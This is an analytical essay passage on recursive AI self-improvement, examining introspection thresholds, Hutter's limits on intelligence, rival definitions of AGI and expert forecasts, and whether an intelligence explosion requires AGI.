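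A second model can act as the judge, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models on digit sequences and compared how each departed from an ideal predictor. Models from the same family departed in more similar ways (a correlation of 0.47) than models from different families (0.29). They call the finding exploratory, and predicting digits is very different from reviewing research. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that AI reviewers who agree have reached their opinions independently.

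No theorem shows that an AI system's judgement has to stay poor. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,633, but finding those factors takes longer. A model could also practise judgement by predicting the results of experiments and then running them. Weak self-assessment keeps current systems below the level of the best researchers, but training could change that.

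### Does a system have to understand itself?

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. He believed that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones in a process that might "become explosive". His self-reproducing machine had a part that did the building and a tape that held a description of the whole.

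Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for recursive self-improvement, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own workings well enough to decide what to change. They call this ability introspection. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain a description of its own code and compute with it, and they use this theorem to prove that introspective self-improving programs are possible. They also prove that these programs are equivalent, in a precise sense, to Gödel machines.

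Zhang and colleagues don't prove that today's models must cross an introspection threshold to keep improving. They call introspection a "candidate necessary condition" and have no single scale on which to place the threshold. They base their view that current models fall short on a review of experiments, in which models show some ability to monitor themselves but have far from complete access to their own workings. They suggest that models may fall short because of this incomplete access and the limited depth of computation in each pass through the network.

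The argument fits a language model on its own better than it fits an agent inside an AI company. A model can't read its weights while answering a question, but a company could give an agent the weights, training code and data as files, which would serve much the same purpose as von Neumann's tape. The agent would still have to understand them. But people built language models without a full description of their own brains, so complete self-knowledge isn't necessary for building a capable machine of a different kind. If the threshold exists, it could delay the start of recursive self-improvement, but it wouldn't limit what happened afterwards. Von Neumann expected growth to become easier beyond it.

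### How high is the ceiling?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers whether intelligence has a maximum. He uses a measure that defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It scores an agent from zero to one by averaging the agent's expected performance over all the environments it might face, giving simpler ones more weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No real computer can run AIXI, but real agents could get closer and closer to it.

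On this measure, intelligence can't grow without limit. But a bounded score can make large differences look small. In Hutter's chess example, perfect play scores 1, so programs that score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 seem almost equally good. Under the equally valid formula 1/(1 − score), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and perfect play scores infinity. Neither scale measures how much the differences would matter in the world. Hutter suggests that a tiny advantage might decide which of two very advanced agents survives or gains power.

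The theorem doesn't show how close human intelligence is to the maximum either. Hutter doubts that we are near it and sees no good argument that we are, but he can't rule it out. If we are, machines might become more intelligent than us without becoming incomprehensible to us. He also thinks an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power is implausible, even with better algorithms. This is his judgement rather than a theorem, and the conflicting estimates of how far software can improve without more chips don't settle it.

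Physical limits are easier to identify. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent infinite computation in a finite time, which would rule out a singularity. But he says the computers of 2012 were so far from those limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would still transform the world beyond recognition. He thought computing power could keep doubling every 18 months for many more decades. Three decades at that rate would multiply it by about a million. Engineering problems, which are not limits in principle, might stop progress much earlier.

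Even a ceiling close to human intelligence would allow enormous change, because Hutter's maximum limits the quality of an agent's decisions, not their speed. An AI no smarter than the best human researchers, but a hundred times faster, could do a century of thinking in a year. Companies could also run many copies of it. No theorem about intelligence rules out their having far more research talent than humanity has ever had, though they would still have to wait for experiments.

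## Does a recursive system need AGI, or would it produce it?

Nobody can calculate Hutter's measure of intelligence for a real system, so people use rougher definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to judge whether AI has reached human level. These definitions differ so much that some researchers think AGI is already here, while a panel of experts with a stricter definition expects it around 2050. Anyone who says recursive self-improvement needs AGI, or would lead to it, therefore has to say which definition they are using.

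Confusion over what AGI means dates back to the term's origins. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The definition in the book that took Legg's phrase as its title also required "autonomous self-control", which most definitions today leave out.

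### Which people, and which tasks?

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ranking AI by how it compares with people across a wide range of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists their thresholds: "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better; "competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult; "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile; and "superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report that the systems of about 2024 were only emerging AGI on this scale. That rating is too old to be much use in judging Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

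Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which people it is compared with. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say they mean competent AGI, but they describe it as median human ability on most cognitive tasks. Most people can't read Korean, so a system that correctly translates a few sentences of a Korean contract into English outperforms the median human, though the median Korean translator would be much harder to outperform.

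A human baseline also rises as better tools let people do more. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. They avoid this problem by comparing AGI with individual people today, and superintelligence with a hypothetical team of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology.

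Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapt the tests psychologists use to measure them in people, and weight them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things from recent experience and retain them.

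Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90%, even though it would forget each day's experiments overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues count only 100% as AGI, so the objection doesn't affect the verdict, but it does make the percentages a poor guide to how far away AGI is. For example, judged by its weakest ability, GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4.

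Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind handle weak spots differently. They also list ten faculties, but they keep the results separate and check whether a system beats the median person in every one. The median would come from a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They don't rate any real model because they think existing tests aren't good enough, with large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). The gaps in tests of learning and metacognition matter a great deal for recursive self-improvement, because weaknesses in these faculties largely explain why the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed as researchers. The agents settled on a method too early and didn't start again when it failed.

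Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its tools. They admit the odd result that a model's intelligence then depends on the harness around it, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. By that rule, the Darwin Gödel Machine became more intelligent when it rewrote its harness, although its language model never changed.

Other definitions are based on work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's own agents don't meet that standard, because people still have to step in on more than half of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude economic value, so a system could score 100% on their scale and still lack the specialised know-how that most jobs require.

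*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) includes sustained, autonomous self-improvement in its definition of AGI. If we accept this, AGI can't come before a self-improving system, but only because of how the paper defines the term.

### The case that AGI is already here

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics argued that AI already has human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They say it is unfair to expect a machine to know everything or avoid all mistakes, since no person does. They also argue that we should judge machines' intelligence the way we judge other people's, from what they say and do.

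They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle requires expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an academic olympiad and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Leading large language models (LLMs) have met the lower two, and in Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

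Philosophers disputed the argument in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin replied that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers. He may be right about intelligence, but this makes little difference to recursive self-improvement, because a machine that reliably builds better machines would have the same effects whether or not it really thinks.

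Will Conner raises a more relevant objection here. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing new goals. Chen and colleagues grant that today's models rarely act unless someone gives them a task, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while only answering questions. If they are right, AGI in this sense could exist for decades without a total recursive system, because an AI that only answers questions can't run a research programme without somebody to keep asking them.

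They also don't count slow learning as a defect, since a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year. In a feedback loop, though, learning speed could be decisive, because the time each round takes limits how fast AI can improve.

Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, sets a much higher bar for AGI than Chen and colleagues do. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system that knew only what physicists knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity. Chen and colleagues would put that achievement in their highest tier, superhuman.

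The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while his "full AGI" covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Under the test he proposes for minimal AGI, a system must pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point.

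| Definition | What AI must match | Verdict on recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The general competence of an individual person | AGI is here |
| Levels of AGI, "competent" | The median skilled adult on most tasks | Not reached by systems of about 2024 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult in ten abilities | GPT-5 at 57% |
| Burnell and colleagues | The median educated adult in ten faculties | None until better tests exist |
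| Legg's minimal AGI | What most people can typically do | Too early to declare it, in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most valuable work | Not reached |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognition | Two to three years away, by his 2026 forecast |

Legg gave his verdict in an interview described in Constantin (2026), *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The institute's launch essay acknowledges that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but the directors, who include Legg and Hassabis, expect those gaps to close soon.

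### Famous theorems and ordinary office work

The gaps became unusually visible in November 2026. On the 23rd, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic version of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, appeared the same month. These results would impress even someone who expected AI to reach the highest of Chen's tiers soon.

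Yet that month Epoch AI also found that no model did any of the tasks drawn from its own work to the standard it expects of employees. The models tended to rate their own output above better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but Fable 5.2 did much better on the office tasks, so systems with similar overall scores can be good at different things.

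These results are compatible because a program can check a proof step by step, but few offices have such a test for a good research plan. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training models on tasks whose answers a computer can verify, and that performance may level off where no such check exists.

Epoch AI's result also does not show that AGI is missing, because its employees are specialists and the median adult would probably fail the same tasks. The result counts heavily against AGI defined by skilled work, but much less against Legg's minimal AGI. It is most informative about automated research, because the tasks included planning research projects and picking out the important findings.

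### Forecasts of different things

The date of AGI also depends on the definition. In an earlier interview, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. By 25 November 2026, he had raised his provisional estimate to 65% for a date before 2028, then 13 months away, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would put it between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is for something close to full AGI, so he seems at least a year more optimistic than Legg.

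In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. A single occupation in which AI lagged could delay that date for years, even if AI had long since transformed the others. Respondents also had to assume that such AI arrives this century, so the medians would be later if they accounted for the possibility that it doesn't.

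Definitions can't explain the whole 20-year gap, because people who expect rapid progress tend to expect it on any definition. These forecasters' recent record is fairly good. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. What the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast stretches in the same way, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035, though a pattern found in such short forecasts might not hold for longer ones. Epoch AI's review of predictions for 2025 gives less support to the claim that experts underestimated progress.

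The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in March 2025 in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up the AI approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since changed their methods as well as their scale, and they train models far more on tasks that take many steps. The respondents could still be right that scaling alone wasn't enough.

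### Must AGI come first?

Good in effect thought that a recursive system needs AGI, because his intelligence explosion begins with a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. His argument shows that such a machine would be enough to start the loop, but not that one is necessary. A machine that excelled at designing AI but was hopeless at everything else could also start it.

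A better argument for putting AGI first is based on the range of work that an AI company's staff do. They decide which projects deserve billions of dollars of compute, guess what customers will want and notice when an exciting result is a fluke. By Amdahl's law, whatever AI can't do will limit the speed of the whole loop, so a total recursive system might need almost as broad a range of abilities as the staff. *RSI Is the New AGI* takes a similar view and places both AGI and recursive self-improvement far away. It predicts that agents will need several breakthroughs before they can manage the whole effort, and it quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, on bottlenecks in data and compute. Barnett's point is different, though, because a shortage of chips would hold up an AGI as well.

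Even if the loop needs broad abilities, no single model has to have them all. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. In an AI company, one agent could write code while others planned experiments and criticised the results. This works only if the agents make up for one another's weaknesses. Adding more agents wouldn't correct a flaw they all share, such as giving up on good ideas too early.

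### Are narrower skills enough?

Many researchers think AI could automate AI research before it becomes generally intelligent. Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to reach that point through coding, and the interviewers' definition of an intelligence explosion didn't mention general intelligence.

The main argument that a recursive system would not need AGI is that AI research happens on computers and uses a limited set of skills. Hearing and vision together make up 20% of the AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, so a system with neither could score at most 80% but still be an excellent AI researcher. Morris's ranking recognises only "narrow" and "general" AI, a choice that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise. An AI that could do every job in a laboratory but nothing outside it would fall somewhere between the two.

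Lacking other abilities would hinder research more. A researcher who couldn't remember last week's failures would keep repeating them, and taking notes helps only if the researcher knows what to record. The evidence from research agents therefore partly supports the narrower-skills view. AI already contributes to the loop without being AGI by most definitions, and Genewein and colleagues think models are plausibly already improving their successors by creating or selecting training data. To carry out the whole loop itself, AI would need good judgement on questions that no program can score. That takes more than coding ability, but nothing in the evidence suggests that it takes the whole range of human cognition.

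### Could the loop produce AGI?

Some people expect recursive self-improvement to produce AGI, as Yudkowsky did with his seed AI and Kokotajlo and his co-authors did in AI 2027. On this view, a company doesn't need to know how to give a model lasting memory or better judgement, as long as it has AI that can find out.

This argument is stronger if the respondents to the 2025 survey were right that scaling isn't enough to reach AGI. Progress would then depend on new ideas, and automated researchers could test far more of them than people can.

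But a recursive loop tends to improve whatever it can measure. Automated researchers that keep whichever changes raise a test score could produce ever better mathematicians and programmers without ever producing good judges of research. Ord similarly argues that even with unlimited compute, it isn't clear that current designs would succeed in areas where no program can rate the results. A loop could therefore run for years, make AI far cheaper and better at checkable work, and still not reach AGI.

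Genewein and colleagues place recursive improvement after AGI, as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are larger scale, new kinds of AI and large groups of agents. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) discusses the same four routes. The routes can overlap. An early loop might help to produce AGI, and a stronger one might then improve it further.

### Could AGI arrive without an explosion?

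Narayanan regards humanlike AI and recursive self-improvement as separate achievements, neither of which guarantees the other. The definitions support this view. If AGI means the ability of the median human, it needn't include the ability to do AI research, since the median human has never trained a neural network. A million copies of such a system could do a lot of routine work without finding a better training method.

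Today's models are already superhuman at many tasks, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be too, rather than to closely match a median person. It could also do things that people can't, such as copy itself along with everything it has learned. They therefore think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level. But AI could pass that level without an intelligence explosion if the feedback from self-improvement is too weak to sustain itself without more chips.

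AGI could still change the world. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year. If that continues for ten years, work that costs $1 billion today will cost less than $1,000. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", and it doesn't require the best AI to become more capable. They also warn that companies may spend much of the saving on larger models, particularly in areas such as cyber-defence, where each side has to keep up with the other.

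### What a declaration of AGI would tell us

If a company declared AGI tomorrow, the news would mean different things depending on how AGI and the loop are related.

| If this is true | AGI is present | AGI is near | AGI is distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI must come first | A lack of general ability no longer prevents full recursion | Full recursion could follow within years | Full recursion is also distant |
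| Narrower skills are enough | Little: research skills matter more | Little: research skills matter more | The loop could still close soon |
| The loop is the route to AGI | Either the loop has done its work or people got there without it | AI should already be speeding up research | The loop is weak, late or stuck on easily scored skills |
| AGI can come without an explosion | The present may be an example | Expect large changes, but not necessarily runaway growth | The date of AGI says little about the date of an explosion |

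Someone who thinks AGI is distant can worry less about recursive self-improvement only if AGI has to come first. A government that waits for AGI before regulating automated research also assumes this order, and the evidence for it is weak. It could also be a mistake to assume that AGI would quickly lead to an explosion. If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI has existed since at least February 2026, and nothing like Good's explosion has followed. That is evidence against a quick explosion from AGI in their modest sense, but not from the full AGI that Hassabis has in mind.

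### Measuring efficiency instead of intelligence

Disagreement about AGI also affects the growth models, because modeling an intelligence explosion requires a number for intelligence. Ord finds no agreement on what that number should measure. AI researchers usually test what a system can do, whereas Chollet argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two systems play chess equally well but one needed a thousand times as many practice games, they have the same capability but, by Chollet's definition, very different intelligence.

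Even if people agreed on what to measure and on every test result, they could still disagree about whether AI progress is speeding up, because the answer depends on the scale they use. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo rating points means odds of ten to one. If chess programs gain 400 points every ten years, their progress can correctly be described as linear, because their ratings rise in a straight line, or as exponential, because their odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten each decade.

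Many modellers avoid the problem by measuring efficiency instead, which has a natural scale, since doing twice as much work on the same chips is twice as efficient. But a model of what Ord calls an "efficiency explosion" doesn't show whether AI would gain the abilities it lacks. Ord argues that even infinite efficiency wouldn't necessarily make the AI better than people at everything.

METR's time horizon, a common measure of general progress, has a similar weakness. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it fails. An AI that makes one mistake every ten hours gets about 90% of one-hour tasks right. At one mistake every 100 hours, it gets 99% right, and at one every 1,000 hours, 99.9%. If it stopped making mistakes, the average time between mistakes would be infinite, but its success rate would only rise to 100%. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on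 the kinds of computer task METR tests, of any length. The AI might still be unable to learn from experience or have an original idea, and another system might do the same tasks with far less compute.
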